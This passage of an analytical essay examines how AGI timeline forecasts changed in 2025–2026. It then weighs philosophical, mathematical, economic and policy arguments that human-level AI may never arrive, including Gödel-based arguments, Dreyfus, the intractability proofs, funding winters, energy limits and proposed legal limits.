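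A year earlier, a similar survey had put these dates at 2060 and 2164. According to Sarma and colleagues, asking about the same milestone in a different way can also change the answer by 10 to 15 years. Grace and colleagues asked some people for the year the chance would reach a certain level, and others for the chance by a certain year. People with settled opinions would give matching answers to both. The medians also don't show how uncertain the respondents were. *The case for AGI by 2030* points out that respondents to the survey gave a 25% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2032.

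The median forecast moved 13 years in one year, so it is a poor guide to the actual date. The shift is better evidence of what surprised researchers, since ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. The 2023 answers also predate reasoning models. The 2023 survey did not appear in a journal until October 2025, and Sarma and colleagues still treated it as the most recent large survey in early 2026. The AAAI survey of March 2025 asked whether scaling would be enough, but did not ask when AGI would arrive.

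Forecasts on public prediction sites have also shortened. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates of the time until AGI on one such site, Metaculus, fell from about 50 years to about five, even when AGI is defined to include robotics. They regard the agreement between different methods as a sign that the shift is real. But the methods aren't very independent, because the people who answer surveys and make forecasts on prediction sites read the same news.

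### How forecasters changed their minds in 2025 and 2026

Hassabis has shortened his forecast more than most. In late 2025 he thought AGI was five to ten years away, by a demanding definition. According to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he requires a system to have all the cognitive abilities people have, and adds, "And I mean all." In May 2026 he told Axios that he expected AGI around 2030, possibly in 2029. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) gives his reasons as the progress of AI agents and his growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path. By October he expected it in 2028 or 2029 and said, "I'm updating nearer and nearer", according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), which cites an interview in WSJ Magazine.

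Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) notes that news outlets disagree about Hassabis's earlier estimates, so the exact size of the change is uncertain. He also told Axios that he had chosen words that were "a little bit provocative" to make governments and economists prepare. But if he still thinks one or two breakthroughs are missing, his new dates are bold. Under the five-year average above, the chance of making one breakthrough within three years is 45%, and the chance of making two is 12%. He must think such breakthroughs now come faster, or that somebody has already made part of them.

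François Chollet had long been sceptical that LLMs were leading to general intelligence. In August 2025, before any model had done well on ARC-AGI-3, he said he had shortened his estimate of the time needed to reach it from about ten years to about five. He did so because models had begun to adapt to new problems instead of only retrieving memorised patterns.

Kokotajlo's estimates have moved in both directions. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists his median dates for AGI, meaning an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His median was around 2070 in 2018 and 2027 by the end of 2022. In February 2025 he moved it to 2028, mainly because colleagues had persuaded him that AI would succeed on benchmarks some time before it could do real work. By January 2026 it was December 2030, after progress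 had turned out somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*, the scenario he and colleagues had published in April 2025.

Several newspapers reported this as a much larger retreat. They compared 2027, which had been the most likely year, with a later median. A forecaster can think 2027 is more likely than any other year and still believe that AGI will probably come later, because it could arrive much further after 2027 than before it.

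In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again, by about a year and a half, which brought Kokotajlo's median to around mid-2029. Time horizons had been growing faster than the group expected, and Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In August the dates became slightly earlier still. The group had by then predicted when AI will automate programming in three ways, based on time horizons, on how much AI speeds up engineers and on AI companies' revenue, and all three gave similar dates. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but Kokotajlo and colleagues chose the numbers for all three, and they acknowledge that they might have been unconsciously biased.

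In January 2026, Eli Lifland, a colleague who uses the same model and data, put his median at the start of 2035, four years later than Kokotajlo's. All the dates given since August also assume that companies move as fast as technically possible and that no government slows them down.

The AI Futures Project's method is strongest up to the point when AI can do all the programming, because until then it follows a trend. After that, its forecast depends on automated researchers finding whatever is still missing, and faster programming alone may not speed up that search much.

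Other predicted dates have moved later. In 2024 Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. In January 2026 he said the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest, and in September he said AI would "beat all fields" by the end of 2027 or in 2028. His date has therefore moved later by about a year each year since 2024. Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* describes his timeline as shrinking, which is true relative to his 2017 estimate of 2030 to 2040.

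Anthropic's official forecast can soon be checked. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, including intellectual abilities at or above the level of Nobel prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* was sceptical. Claude's part in the Riemann proof meets Anthropic's standard in mathematics, at least for solving problems. No public evidence suggests that Claude meets it in most disciplines, so the forecast will probably be wrong, though by a much smaller margin than Simon's.

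Some people expect a longer wait. Ilya Sutskever, who thinks that new research is needed, said in November 2025 that a system able to learn as well as a person was five to 20 years away. Andrej Karpathy said about a decade, because agents still lacked continual learning and other abilities that he thought researchers could develop, but not easily. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that the wait will be several decades. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that Erdil and Lifland disagree less about how fast benchmark scores will rise than about what those scores mean for human-level AI.

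The essay *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* gives other reasons for doubt, including failed predictions by the same people, the lack of a clear effect on productivity, and stock prices that do not reflect AGI within five years. It also calls progress on self-driving cars "dismal", which Waymo's record contradicts. The point about productivity is better, because if AI could already do most jobs, companies should be producing much more with the same staff. But a technology that is one discovery away from human level might have little effect on the economy until somebody makes that discovery, so weak productivity figures are better evidence of what AI can do now than of what it will be able to do by 2030.

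### Putting the two possibilities together

Someone who is unsure whether a new idea is needed can estimate each case separately and then combine them. If q is the chance that known methods are enough, A is the chance of human-level AI by a given date if they are, and B is the chance if they are not, the overall chance is

q × A + (1 − q) × B

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that if known methods are enough, the chance of success is 60% within five years, 90% within ten and almost 100% within 20. If they are not enough, the missing idea has a 50% chance of being found within 15 years, with the same chance each year until it is found, and companies then need three years to turn it into a working system. The last three columns give the overall chance of success for people with different values of q.

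| Within | Known methods are enough | New idea needed | q = 80% | q = 40% | q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 60% | 9% | 50% | 29% | 14% |
| 10 years | 90% | 28% | 78% | 53% | 34% |
| 20 years | 100% | 54% | 91% | 73% | 59% |

These three people agree about how fast engineering moves and how long discoveries take. Their medians differ, at about five, nine and 16 years, only because they disagree about whether an idea is missing.

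The person in the middle would tell a journalist "about nine years", which leaves out most of what they believe. They think there is a 29% chance that human-level AI is less than five years away and a 27% chance that it is more than 20. If AI researchers halved the wait for the missing idea, the chance of human-level AI within ten years would rise from 53% to 65%. The example also assumes that somebody will eventually have the idea. If there is some chance that nobody ever does, all the figures that depend on a new idea should be lower.

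## Weighing the arguments that human-level AI will never arrive

Most forecasts of human-level AI assume that somebody will eventually build it. Davidson, estimating from base rates, started with a 10% chance that it is impossible. A forecaster who still believes there is a 10% chance of this should lower each of those forecasts by a tenth, so a 53% chance of human-level AI within ten years becomes 48%.

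Human-level AI might be impossible, either because no machine can do what people do or because no practical procedure could produce such a machine. It might also be possible but never be built, because money or resources run out or governments forbid it. Impossibility would be permanent, but funding could return and governments could lift their bans.

John Searle's Chinese Room (1980) is about whether a machine can understand, so it isn't really an argument for or against the arrival of human-level AI. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but follows a rulebook so good that Chinese speakers outside the room take the written answers for a native speaker's. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. An essay against AGI, *mind mechanism and materialism* (2025), cites the room as part of its evidence. But Searle assumed that the answers were as good as a native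 speaker's. If he was right, a machine could do everything people do without understanding any of it, and it would still meet most definitions of human-level AI.

### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules for proving theorems. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to write, for any consistent formal system S that includes enough arithmetic, a sentence G that amounts to "S cannot prove this sentence". If S could prove G, it could also prove that G has a proof, which contradicts G. A consistent S therefore can't prove G, so G is true.

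The Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that this refutes the idea that minds are machines. His premises were that the arithmetic a machine can prove corresponds to the theorems of some formal system, and that a person can see that this system's G is true. Since the machine can't prove G, he concluded that the person is not that machine. Engineers could add G as an axiom, but the enlarged machine would have a new G of its own.

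The argument depends on the claim that a person can see that G is true. Gödel proved only that G is true if S is consistent, and a machine can prove that too. To know that G is true, the person must also know that S is consistent. This is a serious problem if S describes the person's own reasoning, because Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* gives Lucas's reply, that people drop contradictions when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent machine would keep both sides. But people can try to be consistent and fail, and a programmer can also make a machine discard contradictions. Paul Benacerraf added that a person might be a machine too complicated for anyone to work out its G.

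The physicist Roger Penrose offered a new version in 1994. Suppose a formal system F captures all my reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, so F is sound. If I add to F the statement that F captures all my reasoning, the enlarged system is also sound. I can therefore see that the enlarged system's Gödel sentence is true. The enlarged system can't prove that sentence, yet it is supposed to capture everything I can work out, which is a contradiction. Penrose concluded that no such F exists.

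This version also requires people to know that their reasoning is sound. The computer scientist Drew McDermott replied by citing Alfred Kempe, who published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map. Mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before one of them found the mistake. Penrose answered that only "unassailable" truths count and that mathematicians can correct the rest, but it is hard to tell which truths are unassailable without waiting to see whether anyone refutes them.

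Even a successful Gödel argument would do little to rule out human-level AI. Lucas claimed only that a mind is better than any given machine in one respect, and no occupation depends on recognising one's own Gödel sentence. Turing had pointed out in 1947 that theorems of this kind limit machines that never make mistakes, and that people don't meet that standard either. The AI systems that do research mathematics make many mistakes and rely on a checker to catch them.

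### Know-how without rules

Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who criticised first-step thinking, gave his main argument in the 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. He thought computers could only follow explicit rules, so they would never acquire skills that people use without following rules. An experienced driver, for example, changes gear by feel and could not state rules for doing it. If someone wrote such rules down, a computer would need more rules to know when each one applied, then rules for applying those, without end. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because they have bodies, needs and a lifetime of familiarity with ordinary situations.

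He was largely right about the programs of his day. But neural networks do not fit his description of a computer, because nobody writes down their rules for recognising a face or continuing a sentence. A network does follow rules for multiplying and adding numbers, but those are not rules for driving, just as the laws of chemistry that govern a driver's brain are not rules for driving.

Dreyfus himself treated neural networks as a more serious prospect in the 1992 edition, but argued that they might need humanlike bodies, needs and emotions to generalise from examples as people do. LLMs have since learned to handle everyday language without any of these, which is strong evidence that he was wrong about much cognitive work. He may still be right about physical skill, where robots are far behind humans. That would make human-level AI harder to build but not impossible, since engineers can give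 a machine a body.

### Minds as complex systems

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend the most sweeping claim, that no machine will ever achieve AGI. They think the mind is entirely physical. They argue that computers can only run mathematical models, that intelligence comes from a complex system (a human body in its natural and social surroundings), and that nobody can ever obtain an adequate model of such a system.

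The argument rests on non-ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process, a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5% a round. But one win and one loss together multiply a player's wealth by 0.9, so a player with 50 wins and 50 losses ends up with about 0.5% of the original money.

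They connect this to machine learning. The usual mathematical guarantee that a trained model will do well on new examples holds only if those examples come from the same distribution as its training data. Human life keeps producing situations unlike earlier ones, so the guarantee never applies.

The lack of a guarantee does not mean the model will fail. People have no guarantee either, yet Landgrebe and Smith say the brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation". So at least one physical system can cope with them, and evolution produced it without any mathematical model. Landgrebe and Smith would still need to show why a trained network can't do the same.

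Their gamble also has a simple solution. A player who stakes only a quarter of their wealth each round multiplies it by 1.125 after a win and 0.9 after a loss. After 50 wins and 50 losses, the player has about 1.9 times the original money. A short program can work out this stake, although the process is still non-ergodic. Landgrebe and Smith rightly warn that the example is far simpler than real complex systems, but since a program can solve it, non-ergodicity alone can't be what defeats computers.

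They also answer the objection that a computer could simulate a brain, since brains obey physical laws. A simulation would need the right equations and the starting state of about 10^26 particles, which nobody could measure. This is a good argument against trying to copy a brain particle by particle, but developers of LLMs have never needed to do that.

Landgrebe and Smith then criticise the benchmarks that others use as evidence for AGI. For example, OpenAI audited 138 programming problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct solutions, which made models look worse. Landgrebe and Smith concede that bad benchmarks don't prove AGI impossible, but they expect tests on continually renewed, unseen data to show that machines can't cope with anything absent from their training. That prediction already looks doubtful, because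 AI systems have learned ARC Prize's secret games and proved theorems that nobody had proved before.

### A proof that learning is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that human-level AI is possible in principle but could take longer than the age of the universe to find. They grant that thinking is a form of computation, but claim to have proved that no practical method can produce a humanlike system by learning from data.

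They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect perfect examples of what people do in different situations. From these she must find a program, no longer than some limit K, that behaves like a person slightly more often than chance. If B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those a person might show in situation s, the program's probability of choosing a humanlike behaviour must be at least

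|B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The first term is the chance of getting it right by guessing blindly. The second is a small margin that depends on n, the length of a situation's description. It can shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of n, such as 1/n². For instance, if two behaviours out of 100 are humanlike, n is 10 and the margin is 1/n², the program has to be right 3% of the time. Ingenia may use any learning method, and she doesn't have to succeed every time.

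The theorem is that this problem is intractable, which means that no method can solve it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. The proof works by contradiction:

1. Take a problem that another researcher has already proved intractable. It supplies examples of inputs labelled 0 or 1, with a promise that either a short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to find out which is true.
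2. Suppose that Ingenia has a fast learning method. Give it these examples, treating the inputs as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the resulting program on new examples, and repeat the whole process several times.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program exists. If not, there almost certainly isn't one. Ingenia's method would therefore solve the intractable problem quickly, so no such method can exist.

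Guerzhoy (2026) notes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that arguments like this depend on assumptions that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. The one that matters most here is NP ⊄ BPP, which says that no fast method can solve every problem in the class NP, even if it makes random choices and is allowed occasional errors. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes".

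The main objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) does not depend on this assumption. Guerzhoy points out that the examples in step 2 need not resemble human behaviour. They can come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including one that uses cryptography to scramble its answers. Human behaviour has a lot of structure. For example, chess players make legal moves, and people mostly write grammatical sentences. The proof does not rule out a method that learns very well from such structured data but fails on scrambled data.

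If the proof did apply to human behaviour, replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels of ImageNet photographs" would prove that computers can't learn to label those photographs either, yet they learned to do so in 2012. Guerzhoy adds an even simpler case, sorting pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below a certain level, which is obviously easy to learn.

The theorem shows that every fast method fails on some distribution, but not that human behaviour is one of those distributions. Guerzhoy compares this with a problem called SAT, in which a computer has to choose true or false for each of many statements so that a list of conditions holds. If each condition has the form "A or B or C", no known method is fast in every case. If each has only two parts, the problem is easy. When A is false, the condition "A or B" forces B to be true, so one choice can settle a chain of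 others, which the computer can quickly check for contradictions. A particular list of conditions may therefore be easy to solve even though SAT is hard in general.

LLMs are also evidence against the way van Rooij and colleagues interpret their theorem. They say it applies to single abilities such as language, and that existing systems fail even Ingenia's very low standard, which is to predict what humans do in a given situation better than chance. Predicting text is a test of this, because writing is human behaviour and the text so far is the situation. A blind guess among 100,000 tokens would be right once in 100,000 tries, while DeepMind's Chinchilla typically gave the correct token a probability of about 14%. Predicting text is much less than human-level cognition, but Chinchilla does it far better than chance.

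Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved the opposite. Human behaviour could still turn out to be intractable to learn, but a proof would need a mathematical definition of humanlike behaviour. It would also have to account for the built-in biases that make real learning methods suit some kinds of data. The fact that people can carry out encryption with pen and paper does not save the theorem. Neither a machine nor another person could predict a message encrypted with a secret random key, so failing at this would not make a machine less than human.

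### The existence of brains

The existence of human brains is an objection to all these arguments, because brains are physical objects that a physical process produced. Guerzhoy applies this objection to the intractability argument, reasoning that if no efficient process can produce human-level language, then either the usual assumptions about hard problems are false or something fantastically unlikely happened on Earth.

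A defender of intractability could accept the second option. However rare intelligent life is, anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where it appeared. Evolution also had billions of years and a vast number of organisms, which no company has.

Children are a better example, since they learn humanlike behaviour from examples in less than 20 years. Evolution has shaped the brain they start with, but this only means that the learning is feasible from the right starting point.

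Brains show that matter can be intelligent, but they don't show that a digital computer can be, and Penrose thinks it can't. He believes that consciousness depends on undiscovered physics and on quantum processes in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. Critics reply that the brain is too warm for such effects to matter much. Even if Penrose were right, engineers might still build an intelligent machine from something other than ordinary chips. Brains also don't show how soon human-level AI could arrive, so their existence doesn't refute a prediction that the search will take 500 years.

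### When the money ran out

People may stop trying before they succeed. In the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI. He concluded in his 1973 report that the field had not delivered the major impact its researchers had promised. He blamed combinatorial explosion. A program with ten options at each step must consider 1,000 sequences to plan three steps ahead, but 10^20 to plan 20 steps ahead, so methods that worked on toy problems failed on real ones. In a televised debate that year, he argued that the general-purpose robot was a mirage.

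British funders then cut AI research at most universities, and large-scale support returned only in 1983. American military funding also shrank in the 1970s, after the ALPAC report had already led to the loss of funding for machine translation. A second collapse came in the late 1980s, when companies found programs built from experts' rules expensive to maintain, and the market for the special computers that ran them disappeared.

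AI research survived both winters. Geoffrey Hinton did his doctorate on AI at Edinburgh during the British cuts, and the method used to train today's neural networks became popular in 1986, shortly before the second winter. The winters probably delayed progress by years, though much of what researchers lacked was computing power that no AI budget of the time could have bought.

The sums are now far larger. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest a combined total of up to about $740 billion that year, mostly in data centres, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. The Next Web reported the same month that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more than their businesses brought in. They can't do this forever, so a crash is a real possibility if AI revenue disappoints.

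A crash would hurt scaling most, because the largest training runs need the most money. But even if spending fell by 90%, the four companies would still invest around $74 billion a year, and the chips they had already bought would keep working. Lighthill could do so much damage because one government paid for nearly all the British research. To stop the research permanently today, several rich companies and more than one government would all have to give up, and nobody could ever start again. A funding collapse could therefore cause a delay of several years, but that risk is a poor reason to expect that human-level AI will never arrive.

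### Text, electricity and chips

Physical shortages will probably slow scaling even if funding continues. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, roughly double the 485 they used in 2025. AI accounts for about three-quarters of the increase. The agency expects delays in grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment to hold back growth.

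If the largest training runs keep growing at their recent rate, they will use about a thousand times as much computing in five years. Doubling the electricity supply isn't enough for that. Better chips and a larger share of the power for training can make up part of the difference, but surely not all of it. Good public text to train on may also run out. And most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, where a war could stop production for years.

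Better methods could compensate for a lot of the hardware that these limits would make unavailable. They have been cutting the computing needed by an estimated factor of six a year. Sarma and colleagues also note that some credible forecasters expect AGI within one to four years, in which case most of the shortages would come too late to prevent it.

Energy cannot be a fundamental barrier either. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 175 kilowatt-hours a year. The electricity that data centres are expected to use in 2030 would power 5.7 billion brains. If human-level AI needs more electricity than the world can supply, that is probably because its designers have not yet found an efficient way for it to learn.

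### Deliberate limits

Governments or companies could also decide not to build human-level AI. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed giving government the power to block risky training, and waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause. If ten such models still separate today's systems from human-level AI, waits of 90 days would add about two and a half years.

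Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed on 30 November that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise those limits only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. These limits start above the human level, so they would not prevent human-level AI.

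Legislation could be stricter. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three major proposals in the US Congress in early December that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. None of the three is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. American law also would not bind Chinese companies.

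People who propose limits on AI mostly want to make the arrival of very capable AI safer, and many propose them because they expect it soon. Some campaigners want to ban superintelligence, at least until scientists agree that it would be safe. Such a ban could last, since scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and, as far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a person since. But few people wanted human clones, while companies and armies have strong reasons to want human-level AI.

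A lasting ban would also become harder to enforce. If governments capped the computing used in any training run at a hundredth of what human-level AI required at the time, and better methods kept cutting that requirement sixfold a year, a run under the cap would be enough to produce human-level AI in less than three years. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, or also restrict research into better methods, everywhere and indefinitely.
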